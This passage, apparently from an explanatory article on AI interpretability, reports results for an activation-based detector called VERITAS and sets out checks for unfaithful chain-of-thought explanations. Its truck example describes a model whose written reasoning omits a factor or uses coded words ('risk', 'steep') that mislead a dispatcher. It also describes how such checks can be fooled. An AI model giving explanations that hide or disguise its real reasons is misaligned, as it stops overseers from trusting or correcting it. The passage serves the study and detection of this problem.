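Across five datasets, VERITAS reached an average balanced accuracy of about 0.74, compared with about 0.65 for the best competing method and 0.5 for guessing. A classifier moved to a new dataset without retraining kept 88 to 90 percent of its balanced accuracy, but this percentage overstates how well it transferred because guessing alone scores 0.5. For example, a fall from 0.72 to 0.63 keeps 88 percent of the balanced accuracy but loses about 40 percent of the advantage over guessing.

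The experiments don't establish that VERITAS reads the computation behind a decision. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains of thought, mostly written by other models, through Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and read those two models' activations. The results show that the activations of a model reading a text contain useful evidence about the text, but they wouldn't contain a reason represented only in the model that wrote it. Many of the labels also came from experts who had seen only the text.

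A more general objection is that words drawn from activations are themselves a coarse explanation. The lens turns thousands of numbers into a few words, using an average that may not suit the case. VERITAS also takes its words from a list of 2,048. If "camera" isn't on the list, the detector can't name the camera, which is the vocabulary mismatch again. Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they recommend treating the output as a diagnostic tool, not the true explanation.

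A second coarse account can still be useful if it fails in different ways from the first. If the written reasoning mentions only the schedule but the lens produces the word "camera" from the activations, the overseer has a specific discrepancy to investigate. The lens also isn't directly rewarded for pleasing people, whereas a program rewarded for convincing descriptions of activations could become another human simulator. As with a probe, an experimenter can test the word by changing the part of the activations it came from. Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence, because both could omit the same thing.

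### Matching the check to the fault

The best check depends on whether the explanation omits a factor, merges several, or states something false.

| Fault | Most suitable check | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a factor the tester suspects | Counterfactual simulation | Predict the route with the camera off |
| Omission of a factor nobody suspects | An information measure, then the activations | Find that the load leaves 0.094 bits unexplained, then look for what accounts for them |
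| Merging | Counterfactual simulation, changing one factor at a time | Change the danger to the bridge without changing the fine |
| False reason | Changing the stated reason | Make the bridge level |
| False account of the method | Swapping activations | Replace the stored load and see whether the route changes as claimed |

Information measures are poor at detecting merging and falsehood because they don't depend on what words mean. Suppose the truck's model writes "the risk is high" whenever a crossing would be recorded as a breach, and "the risk is low" otherwise. Its reasoning then contains everything needed to predict the route and could score perfectly, but a dispatcher would think "risk" meant damage to the bridge. Even "the bridge is steep" would score perfectly if the model wrote it only when a breach would be recorded.

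Counterfactual simulation catches both mistakes if the reader takes the words in their ordinary sense. But a simulator trained on enough examples might learn that "steep" means "recorded" and predict the route correctly. Testers can guard against this by using a simulator or person that has never seen the agent's earlier explanations.
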